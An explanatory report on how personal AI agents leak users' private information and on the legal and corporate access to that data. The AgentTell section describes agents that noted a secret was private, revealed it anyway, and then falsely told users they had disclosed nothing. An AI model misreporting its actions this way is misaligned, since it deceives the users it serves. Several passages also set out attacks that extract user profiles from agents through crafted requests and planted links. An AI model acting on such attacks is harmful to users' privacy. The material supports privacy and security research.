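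The researchers also tried the attack on three commercial services that developers use to give agents a memory, from Google, Amazon and the startup Mem0. They loaded each service with the chat histories of invented people and chose 20 pieces of information that it had demonstrably retained. With only three requests per test, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best rival. The samples were small, and on Google's service the margins of error overlapped. In one test, the attacker asked for lesser-known destinations in Iceland. The agent's answer focused on places that suit photographers, and UMPeek inferred that the user was interested in travel photography.

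OpenClaw revealed its users' preferences even faster. In all 25 cases that Li and colleagues examined, its first answer contained a choice that matched the retained preference, such as recommending a scenic bike ride. But they chose these cases from the facts OpenClaw had retained, which were only 28 of the 206 they checked. Its small user model therefore gave users some protection, since an agent can't act on a preference it hasn't retained.

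UMPeek's setting also limits who could use it. A shop that sells washing machines has no plausible reason to ask Ines's agent to arrange catering. A colleague who asks the agent to plan a team dinner and then a weekend trip would find it much easier to use, especially if the agent accepts such requests without checking with Ines.

### Why a shorter memory doesn't hide its meaning

Earlier attacks on agents' memories mostly tried to make the agent repeat stored text, and summarizing the memory works fairly well against them. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid invented codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in long chat histories, then tried to get them back by asking directly, asking indirectly and pretending to be developers.

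When the agent stored the user's messages in full, the attacks recovered the exact code 73% of the time with one AI model and 70% with another. When it stored only a summary of key facts, the rates fell to 29% and 28%, a reduction of about 60%. (Li and colleagues cite the same study as reporting a reduction of 64 to 76%.) The agent's ability to answer questions about the user fell by only four or five percentage points.

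That helps protect passwords and account numbers, which are useless to a thief unless every character is right. But the summary keeps a dietary preference such as "vegetarian" because the agent needs it to choose restaurants, and an attacker can use that fact without the original wording. Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies, so their test could not have detected this kind of leak.

Summaries also create a second copy of whatever they keep. When Chen and colleagues deleted a code from the original messages but not from the summary, they could still recover it about 20% of the time. When they deleted it from both, they could no longer recover it.

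### What the defenses cost

Li and colleagues tested three defenses against UMPeek. PrivacyChecker checks whether the information in a response is appropriate to share in that situation. The Theory-of-Mind defense has the agent consider what the other side could do with its response. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares what the agent would choose with and without the user model, adds up the differences over successive requests, and withholds the personalized choice once the total passes a threshold.

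In the table, the recovery and prediction scores are averages over the four benchmarks, and lower is better for privacy. The other columns show how well the agent did its job on each benchmark, and higher is better.

| Defense | Recovery | Prediction of new choices | Multiple choice | Everyday tasks | Tool use | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
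| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

After 16 follow-ups, the UMPeek attack still recovered about 65% as much information against PrivacyChecker as against an undefended agent, and about 90% as much against the Theory-of-Mind defense. Both defenses judge one response at a time, but the attacker learns from the combination. For example, choosing a vegetarian restaurant and choosing a vegetarian caterer can each look harmless, but together they reveal more about the user.

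The counterfactual defense reduced recovery to just under 40% of the undefended level, but it made the agent less useful, with task scores 9% to 34% lower than under the Theory-of-Mind defense. This is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal the user's diet are also the ones that get the user a suitable dinner. Li and colleagues tried three thresholds, but none stopped the recovery while keeping the agent as useful as it was without a defense.

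The counterfactual defense, though the strongest, also did little to stop attackers from predicting the user's choices. Its prediction score was 0.27, about the same as the Theory-of-Mind defense's and slightly worse than PrivacyChecker's. This weakness matters because a seller may care more about what Ines will accept than about the facts in her file.

### What a website learns from clicks

A website can learn about an agent's user by offering the agent several options and recording which one it clicks, without sending it any requests.

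*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2026), also released in September, tests this. In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union on one website, then registers the user for a community event on another. The event's website lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or without one. The user has told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." Agents that had read the user's affiliation still registered through the matching organization in 90.3% of sessions.

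The full test had 20 such scenarios and 100 tasks, and the researchers ran 9,760 sessions with six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. When the agent had learned a secret on the first website, it clicked the option that revealed the secret in 61.1% of sessions and the neutral option in 31.2%. When it had not visited the first website, it chose the neutral option in 87.2% of sessions. The researchers also varied the secret and shuffled the options. Agents picked a given option 61.1% of the time when it matched their secret and 1.2% of the time when they held a different one, so they weren't just picking options they preferred regardless of the secret.

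Many agents leaked information that they had identified as private. In 18.1% of the sessions with a secret, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but in 56.7% of those sessions it revealed the secret anyway. After 34.5% of leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal information. For example, Claude opened a website's guide for Premium subscribers, and the website logged the click. Claude then assured the user that it had used the plan's name only "internally to pick the correct guide to open".

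The agents rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had an account with, but they often revealed the user's occupation or subscription plan. They may recognize that naming a bank discloses something about the user, but not that opening a page for nurses does too. They also leaked more when the first task required them to use the secret than when the secret was merely on the page.

The websites were simple and invented, and the neutral option was always just as good. On a real website, registering through the union might be cheaper, and the user might prefer the discount to the privacy.

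Agents also disclose too much on real shopping sites. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay along with personal details, some irrelevant to the purchase. An agent looking for glucose test strips might also know that the user was recently divorced. On Amazon, one agent openly disclosed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times through typed text. On eBay, the same agent disclosed more by typing. In a small trial with 13 invented shoppers, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised its disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to that information. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand generally helped the agents complete their tasks.

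A website that actively tests the agent can learn more. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, had an attacker add a link to a page that the agent would read. The link led to the attacker's site, which offered a menu of sources. An agent that picked the page on stress would next see pages on stress from work, family, money or study, and each click narrowed down what the user wanted to know. From these clicks, the attack reconstructed user profiles with an F1 score of 0.80. Four existing defenses lowered the score by at most 0.03, since the agent never sent private text for them to catch. Having the agent download every linked page and choose among the copies in private cut the score to 0.39 but required more than four times as many downloads.

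General patterns in an agent's activity may not be enough to reveal its private information, and an observer seems to need to know what the agent chose. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) compared 244 pairs of agent runs that differed only in the private information the agent held. The comparison used 33 structural features of each run, with none of its content, and found no reliable sign of the secret. A small difference appeared at one stage, but the researchers traced it to how they had built the data.

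### From preferences to a way of deciding

UMPeek and AgentTell recovered facts and preferences. Neither tried to recover a whole decision-process model.

The closest experiment concerns one number that shapes a decision, the most a person is willing to pay. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of Alice, whose agent negotiates the price of health insurance with a secret limit of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then raises its offer by $250 to $2,850 and by $100 to $2,950. If the raises keep shrinking in the same proportion, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can estimate Alice's limit without seeing it.

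Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with secret budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three programs to infer the budget from the agent's behavior. The programs came within about $300 of the true budget in 82% to 83% of cases. Always guessing the middle of the range would have succeeded in about 10%. Adding random variation to the offers cut the programs' success rate to between 32% and 40%, but it also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 97.0% to 90.4%.

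The simulated agents' behavior was unusually easy to interpret, because they followed a fixed formula that raised the offer to the full budget by the last round. A real agent could stop earlier or bargain less predictably. On the other hand, Rani's programs only observed, whereas a real counterparty could choose its offers to test the agent.

A shop could use the same approach to measure how Ines weighs risk. It might offer her agent the same machine with and without a guarantee, at different prices. If the shop assumes she would pay between 0% and 40% extra for the guarantee, each answer could halve that range, and five answers would narrow it to 1.25 percentage points. This assumes that the agent answers consistently and keeps negotiating. No known study has tested the method on a personal agent.

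Even research that identifies a person's way of deciding as a target for attackers has not measured how much of it they can recover. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, studied "persona skills", portable files that let an agent imitate a particular person. They list "decision patterns" among the things an attacker might learn by questioning such an agent. But their tests of the agent scored personal attributes and the person's characteristic language, and used simulated people.

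Recovering the whole process would probably take much longer than recovering a preference, because some parts of the process appear only in certain situations. On any day, a shop could measure how much Ines values a guarantee. But to learn about her haste before deadlines, it would have to deal with her agent both when she was in a hurry and when she wasn't.

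## Subpoenas, warrants and court orders

Suppose Ines lives in the United States and the refurbished washing machine floods the apartment below. Her neighbor sues, claiming Ines noticed a leak on Friday night and ignored it because her parents were arriving in the morning. The neighbor's lawyer wants the information her agent holds and can use the law to get it.

| Tool | Who issues it | What it does |
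|---|---|---|
| Civil discovery | The two sides in a lawsuit, supervised by a judge | Makes each side give the other material relevant to the dispute |
| Subpoena | Usually a lawyer or prosecutor, without a judge's approval beforehand | Orders someone to provide documents or testimony, unless a judge quashes (cancels) it |
| Warrant | A judge, if the police show probable cause | Lets the police search for and take specified things |
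| Preservation order | A judge | Makes someone keep data, without giving it to anyone |

The neighbor could demand the agent's files from Ines in discovery and subpoena her platform provider. If the police suspected her of flooding the building for the insurance money, they could ask for a warrant. A preservation order would stop the provider from deleting her data in the meantime. Providers also report some users to the police without being asked.

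### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search. But the Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips held by their bank, and in 1979 it said the same of the phone numbers people dial. The Court reasoned that people who voluntarily give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on to the government. Applied literally, this third-party doctrine would let the police obtain, without a warrant, anything Ines's agent sends to a server.

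The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. It reasoned that these records reveal far more about a person's life than bank records do, and that people don't really choose to share them, since they can hardly live without a phone.

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this to the location history that Google keeps for users who turn it on (*Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The Court held that obtaining even two hours of this history is a search. It rejected the argument that users gave up their privacy by turning the feature on, because nearly everything people do on a phone involves a similar step. It also compared the history to emails, calendars and a "personal journal", which users regard as their own even when a company stores them.

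A memory page that Ines can read and correct fits that description well. A decision-process model that she never sees is more like the cell-tower records than a journal, since few phone users ever look at those records. The Court protected them too, because they revealed so much.

Neither ruling was about AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that *Chatrie* alone doesn't settle the question, because it rests on the privacy of people's movements. They would combine it with *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the police need a warrant for emails held by a provider.

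Courts may not agree. Fallon notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Even if police needed a warrant for Ines's data, they could get one if they had good evidence against her.

### Warrants for chat records

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, sets out what investigators need to obtain different kinds of data from communications and storage companies. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and answers count as the contents of communications under this law, so the police need a warrant for them. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* argues instead that consumer chatbots probably fall outside the law. In practice, federal investigators have been getting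 warrants for chats anyway. The dispute also matters in civil cases, because the law limits what private litigants can subpoena from a provider.

Company policies fill some of the gap. OpenAI says it gives user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, according to Pfefferkorn.

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data came in September 2025. Investigators in a child exploitation case knew their suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that prompt. OpenAI apparently gave investigators a spreadsheet of data, according to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2025).

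This was a "reverse" warrant, which orders a company to identify who did a particular thing. Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account this way could probably also list every account that had entered a given prompt.

Challenging a warrant in advance is difficult. In June 2026, Kim, a defendant in a securities fraud case, asked a federal court in Manhattan to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records, which he said would reveal his discussions with his lawyer. The judge told OpenAI not to respond until the court had ruled (Inner City Press, 2026). The court then refused to block the warrant but left Kim free to claim that particular items were privileged.

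Police can also get chats from a suspect's phone, and litigants can get them in discovery. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (*The Washington Post*, August 2026), Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases over two years that cited chatbot logs. They caution that the real number of uses is unknown because police and litigants don't have to present everything they collect. In one of these cases, over a $500 million company takeover, a Delaware court found in March 2026 that the buyer's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching the agreement, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

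### Heppner and the rulings that disagree

Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to help him prepare reports on his possible defense after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. The reports included information from his lawyers, and he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents found 31 of these documents when they searched his home with a warrant. The agents did not get the documents from Anthropic, so storing copies at home did not protect him.

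Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, ruled in February that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two parts of this test, if not all three:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy said that it collected prompts and answers, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
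- Heppner did not write to Claude to get legal advice, which Claude says it can't give. Rakoff called this a closer question, and suggested that the answer might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use it.

Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. The lawyers had not asked for the documents, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

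Other courts have ruled differently from Rakoff on work product. A week before his written opinion, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI materials of a self-represented civil litigant. It called AI programs "tools, not persons", according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in March.

In June, two state courts went further. A Texas business court expressly rejected the argument from *Heppner* and protected most of a company principal's ChatGPT conversations, even though he wasn't a lawyer.

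A day later, in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for everything a self-represented defendant had used to draft his court filings. Fischer found it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using such tools, as Mondaq's *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

*Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (National Law Review, 2026) attributes much of the conflict to the difference between privilege and work-product protection. Privilege requires confidentiality, which a chatbot's terms of service can undermine. Work-product protection survives unless the material reaches the opponent or becomes much more likely to. But even the generous rulings cover only preparation for a lawsuit, so they would protect Ines's notes on her defense against the neighbor but not what her agent learned while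 she was shopping.

### The two OpenAI orders

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The court has issued two kinds of order about users' chats, and press accounts sometimes treat the two as one.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including chats that users had deleted. Publishers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete the evidence. Wang rejected a user's objection that the order amounted to mass surveillance, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge. The court later scaled the order back, but data OpenAI had already preserved could still be used in the case, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski.

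The second was a production order for chats. OpenAI itself had proposed a sample of 20 million de-identified logs (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). It then asked to search the sample and provide only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. OpenAI argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. Stein upheld Wang's decision on January 5, 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

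The preservation order affected far more people than the production order, but the data stayed with OpenAI. The production order gave a sample of chats to the company's opponents, under a protective order limiting their use. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, so the sample was at most about one in a thousand and would rarely include enough of one person's chats to show how they make decisions. The greater risk to Ines is that a court can stop a provider from deleting her data, so it would still exist if someone later requested her records by name.

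### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law has no third-party doctrine. The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK, can protect information about someone's private life even when a company holds it.

Police can still obtain a user's data from the provider. Under an EU regulation that took effect in August 2026, a court in one member state can order a provider in another to produce a user's content, normally within ten days and in emergencies within eight hours. The suspected crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. British police can apply to a judge for a production order, and an agreement with the United States lets British authorities send some orders directly to American companies.

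The difference is greater in civil cases. Most EU countries have nothing as broad as American discovery, so a litigant there would struggle to get an order for millions of strangers' chats. English courts require the parties to disclose relevant documents, but judges control the scope more tightly than in the United States.

### Asking a model what its user would have done

A log might show that Ines asked her agent about a puddle on Friday night. If it doesn't, the neighbor's lawyer might want to ask her decision-process model whether she would have called a plumber or put down a towel if she had seen a puddle that night.

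Lawyers have questioned an AI model for evidence. In *Heppner*, prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Judge Rakoff cited its answer that it was not a lawyer. That answer was evidence about Claude, rather than about a person Claude was modeling. No court is known to have decided whether someone can be forced to let an opponent question a model of them, or whether the model's answers are admissible.

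The neighbor could argue that asking the model questions counts as testing it, since the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other side's electronic data. Ines could reply that discovery covers existing material and does not require her to create new evidence. Courts have sometimes made companies run new searches on their databases, but those searches retrieve recorded facts. The model's answer would be a new prediction, and might change with the wording of the question.

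If the neighbor's lawyer received a copy of the model, the lawyer would not need to compel an answer. The lawyer could also ask it the most Ines would pay to settle the case. That has nothing to do with whether she ignored a leak, so a judge would have good reason to forbid the question, but the ban would be hard to enforce once the lawyer had the copy. It would be safer for a neutral expert to hold the model and ask it only questions that the judge had approved.

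In a criminal case, a warrant has to describe what the police may take, but a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it. The police could argue that questioning a lawfully seized model is just a way of analyzing it, like running forensic software on a phone, while Ines could argue that every question is a new search.

Ines might also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which stops the government from forcing people to testify against themselves. The Supreme Court has held that this right generally doesn't cover the contents of documents people wrote voluntarily, and Ines wouldn't be answering the questions herself. Still, questioning her digital twin is closer to interrogating her than reading her diary is.

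The police could go further and use a reverse warrant to ask a provider which of its users would have been likely to commit a certain crime, making people suspects because of a prediction. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that warrants for the location data of everyone near a crime scene were unconstitutional general warrants. The same objection would apply with more force to a warrant for predictions about users.

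### Whether a court would admit the answer

Unlike the model's prediction, what Ines typed to her agent is her own statement, and an opponent can usually use it against her.

It would also face a character-evidence objection under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally bars a party from using someone's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. The rule excludes arguments such as "She cuts corners under pressure, so she ignored the leak." Rule 406 does allow evidence of habit, meaning a regular response to a specific, repeated situation. If Ines had put down a towel at each of a dozen earlier leaks, the neighbor could try to prove that habit from the records. But the model would be most useful for situations she had never faced, and she would have no habit in those.

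Some cases depend on what a person would have done. If Ines sued the shop for failing to warn her that the machine might leak, she might have to show that a warning would have changed her decision. The shop could cite her model's prediction that, two days before a deadline, she would have bought the machine anyway. The character rule applies less clearly here, because the prediction concerns a choice she never faced.

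The shop would also have to show that the prediction was reliable, as Rule 702 requires of expert evidence. The research so far would give Ines's lawyer plenty of grounds to dispute this. Digital twins built from surveys were poor at telling people apart, and a model built from years of her purchases has not been tested.

An expert could also keep rewording a question until the model gave a helpful answer, but a recent ruling would make that harder to hide. A US district judge held that the AI prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to review were part of the basis for her opinion, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts. By the same reasoning, an expert who questioned a model of Ines would probably have to disclose every version of the question. Ontario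 is considering a rule that would let courts demand the inputs behind AI evidence, according to *Prompts and Production* by the law firm Blakes.

Predictions are easier to introduce at sentencing, where the usual rules of evidence don't apply. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court also required a warning that such scores are based on group data. Prosecutors might argue that a decision-process model avoids this limitation because it describes one person.

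### Forged requests

Criminals can obtain user data by impersonating police. US law lets providers disclose user data without a warrant when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests the previous year to get customers' addresses and phone numbers from Apple and Meta. In 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were sending fraudulent emergency requests from hacked government email accounts.

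Forged emergency requests work because the provider has little time to check them and fears the consequences of refusing a real one. An AI provider could mistakenly disclose much more than an address. It could expose many forgeries by calling the police department on a number it found independently. In an emergency involving Ines, it could release only what would help find her, such as a recent location, and withhold its model of how she shops, which would rarely help save her life.

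### A privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with AI should have legal protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. Such a privilege would usually keep Ines's chats out of court even if they were relevant, whereas a warrant requirement would still let police with probable cause read them.

Supporters point out that people already tell chatbots what they would tell a therapist. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues in a post on police access to chat logs that people would be less willing to use AI to learn or seek help without privacy. EFF concludes from this only that police need a warrant.

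In his opinion, Rakoff quotes the law professor Ira Robbins to make the main objection to such a privilege. Recognized privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. An AI model has no license that could be revoked. Lawmakers could impose duties on the company instead, but then the privilege would depend on how well those duties worked.

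Another objection is that this privilege, like any privilege, would keep evidence out of court, and it could exclude a great deal because people use chatbots for almost everything. It might also protect AI companies from lawsuits over what their products told people. That risk would be smaller if the privilege belonged to the user, who could give it up to sue. Lawmakers could also limit it to conversations in which the AI takes the place of a lawyer or therapist, though a personal agent may handle a medical worry and a grocery order in the same chat.

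A privilege for conversations might not cover a decision-process model at all. Privileges generally protect what people say in confidence, but an agent can learn just as much from what they do. Ines's agent inferred from her orders that she panics before deadlines, which she had never told it.

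## What the platform provider can see

Police and litigants have to make a legal demand to get the information Ines's agent has about her, but the platform provider already holds it. The company's own rules mostly determine how much of it staff may read and how long the company keeps it.

### The path of one request

When a personal agent runs on a company's servers, many more people typically have the technical ability to read the user's data than the company's rules allow.

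| Step | What the data contains | Who could technically read it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her device sends the request | Her words, device details, rough location | The provider, once its servers decrypt the request | The provider's software |
| The provider adds memory | Preferences, past chats, connected mail | Administrators of the provider's systems | The provider's software |
| The AI model works out an answer | All of the above, as plain text | Those administrators, and possibly the company that owns the servers | The provider's software, including safety scanners |
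| The agent visits a shop | Web pages, logins, whatever the agent types | The provider, and the shop for its own pages | The provider's software and the shop |
| The provider logs the exchange | The question, the answer and the steps between | Staff who can open the logs, and contractors who receive copies | Staff and contractors with an approved reason |
| The agent updates the user model | New facts and guesses about Ines | Staff who can open the memory store | Staff and contractors with an approved reason, and Ines in part |

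Ines's six-word request reveals little until the agent adds what it needs to answer well, such as her parents' visit, her dislike of returning things and her sister's opinion of used appliances. Some of these details may then go to other companies. For example, OpenAI says that ChatGPT can use remembered details, such as a person's location or diet, to write better web searches.

The AI model needs all of this as readable text. *PROMPTPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a web browser, whose maker normally plays no part in what people do on a page. Encryption can protect Ines's question on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but the server has to decrypt the question to answer it. Someone with enough control over the server could read it then, unless the provider uses hardware designed to keep its own staff out.

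An agent that acts for its user gives the provider even more data. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini's mobile apps can collect contacts, call and message logs, and what is on the screen. When Gemini's agent used a remote browser, Google also collected screenshots and the cookies that kept the user logged in to websites.

Google's notice now also covers information about the AI model's thinking steps, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. An agent might tell Ines only "yes" after noting in its reasoning that she usually accepts the first adequate machine when a deadline is close. If the provider logged that reasoning, it would have part of a decision-process model that Ines had never seen.

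Afterwards, the agent may save information from the conversation to memory. It could turn a question about one washing machine into a lasting note that Ines is open to refurbished goods, and it might use that note when she shops for a phone.

### What the providers' terms allow

OpenAI describes how it treats personal accounts in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), Google does so in its notice, and Anthropic does so in *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The Google column shows its terms as of May 2026. Google revised the notice again on October 13.

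| | ChatGPT, March to November 2026 | Gemini, May 2026 | Claude, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the company keeps chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | 18 months by default, but up to three years if a person has reviewed them | Five years if the user allows training |
| Training and human review to improve the AI | Unless the user opts out | While a setting called Keep Activity is on | If the user allows it |
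| What continues without that permission | Reviews for abuse, support and legal matters | Safety reviews and 72 hours of storage | Use of feedback and of chats flagged for safety |
| Business accounts | No training by default | Separate terms | Separate terms |

In 2025, Meta's terms for its AI services also let the company review conversations, either automatically or by having people read them. Those terms predate Muse.

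### Storage after deletion

Deleting a chat may leave copies of it elsewhere. OpenAI's 30-day limit doesn't apply to chats it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account, or to chats it must keep for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. Google keeps copies of reviewed chats for up to three years. It disconnects them from the user's account to protect privacy, so deleting the original chats doesn't delete the copies.

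The user model holds another copy of what the user has told the agent. If Ines deletes the chat in which she mentioned her sister's advice, ChatGPT may still have a saved memory of it, and if she deletes only the memory, the chat remains. She can also tell ChatGPT not to mention the subject again, but OpenAI says this only reduces future references to it. To remove the fact completely, she would have to check the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

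Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats either. If she later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from them.

### Training

Users who refuse to let a company train on their conversations can lose more features with an agent than with a chatbot. As of May 2026, Gemini's agent could use its remote browser only while Keep Activity was on, and turning the setting off also disconnected Gmail and other Google Workspace apps. To have the agent read her mail and shop for her, Ines would have had to let Google use her chats for training and human review.

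OpenAI lets people opt out of training separately, but the choice applies only to new conversations. If Ines leaves training on, OpenAI may train its models on her chats and on what ChatGPT remembers about her.

Training an AI model on Ines's chats doesn't necessarily put a profile of her into the model, which learns from a vast number of conversations. But the survey research on digital twins suggests that a company can also learn about her from other people's data. Opting out would keep her chats out of training, but the company could still apply to her what it had learned from other shoppers.

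### Human review

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarize what the user wanted, then rate several possible answers from one to seven.

Reviewers also receive a "user memories summary", which can include personal context from earlier conversations and sometimes the user's location. A reviewer may need it to judge whether ChatGPT personalized an answer well. But a contractor checking one question about a washing machine might also read personal details from Ines's earlier conversations.

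Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI uses software called Privacy Filter to remove names, addresses, emails and phone numbers before review. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, especially in short conversations.

Removing every name would still leave a lot of information. Yang and colleagues used software to remove the identifying details from real prompts, and a profiler still recovered an average of 1.93 labels per prompt from a list of interests and characteristics that advertisers use. A reviewer who can't identify Ines would have trouble using such facts against her, but her town, her job and her parents' travel dates together might be enough to identify her.

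OpenAI has a good reason to use human reviewers. Some of them were teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less eager to flatter and agree with people), and several lawsuits blame an earlier model's sycophancy for contributing to suicides. A company that never looked at real conversations could easily miss such a fault. This is a reason to read a sample of conversations, but it applies equally to a sample drawn only from people who clearly agreed to take part.

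Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI on September 16. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Cox's report doesn't establish that the number is in the millions.

In response to Cox's report, OpenAI said that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a chat, and that it had already stated on its website that people may review content to "improve model performance". When 404 Media, which published the report, asked whether OpenAI had ever explicitly told users about contractors, the company did not answer directly.

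By October, the page listed four reasons why staff and outside contractors may read content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the AI unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also says on the page that it limits access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and logs every access. The dispute over consent may depend on whether such a page and a setting that is on by default give users enough notice. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* points out that switching the setting off doesn't remove chats OpenAI has already collected.

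Other companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review Claude conversations only when the user has allowed the company to use them to improve its models, and that it first removes account details such as email addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. That statement covers reviews to improve the models, but Anthropic also reviews conversations for safety.

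### Safety scanning and reports to police

A provider can't make safety scanning optional, since someone planning a crime would turn it off. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. OpenAI may keep even temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety. It can also still use earlier context in rare, high-risk situations after a user turns off memory.

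Scanning also leads people to read harmless conversations. Suppose 900 million people use a chatbot in a week, 900 of them make a genuine threat, and a scanner catches 90% of those 900 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 810 users who made a threat and about 90,000 who didn't. The company would need people to read the flagged conversations before it called the police, and fewer than one in a hundred of those conversations would contain a genuine threat.

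In a case reported in October 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. A message the next day mentioned a new gun. She said she had been using Claude as a diary. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to the police, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat.

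The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Prosecutors could argue that she broke it because Anthropic's reviewers were able to read her messages, even if she never meant anyone to see them.

The Florida threat was at least the third in a Claude conversation to reach police since August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. One of the others led to an arrest in San Antonio. In another, a user threatened Anthropic's chief executive, but police did not arrest or charge the user.

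Anthropic's privacy policy, effective September 10, lets it disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower standard for emergency requests from police, which must involve danger of death or serious physical injury. The report lists no emergency requests in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't count cases that Anthropic refers to the police on its own initiative.

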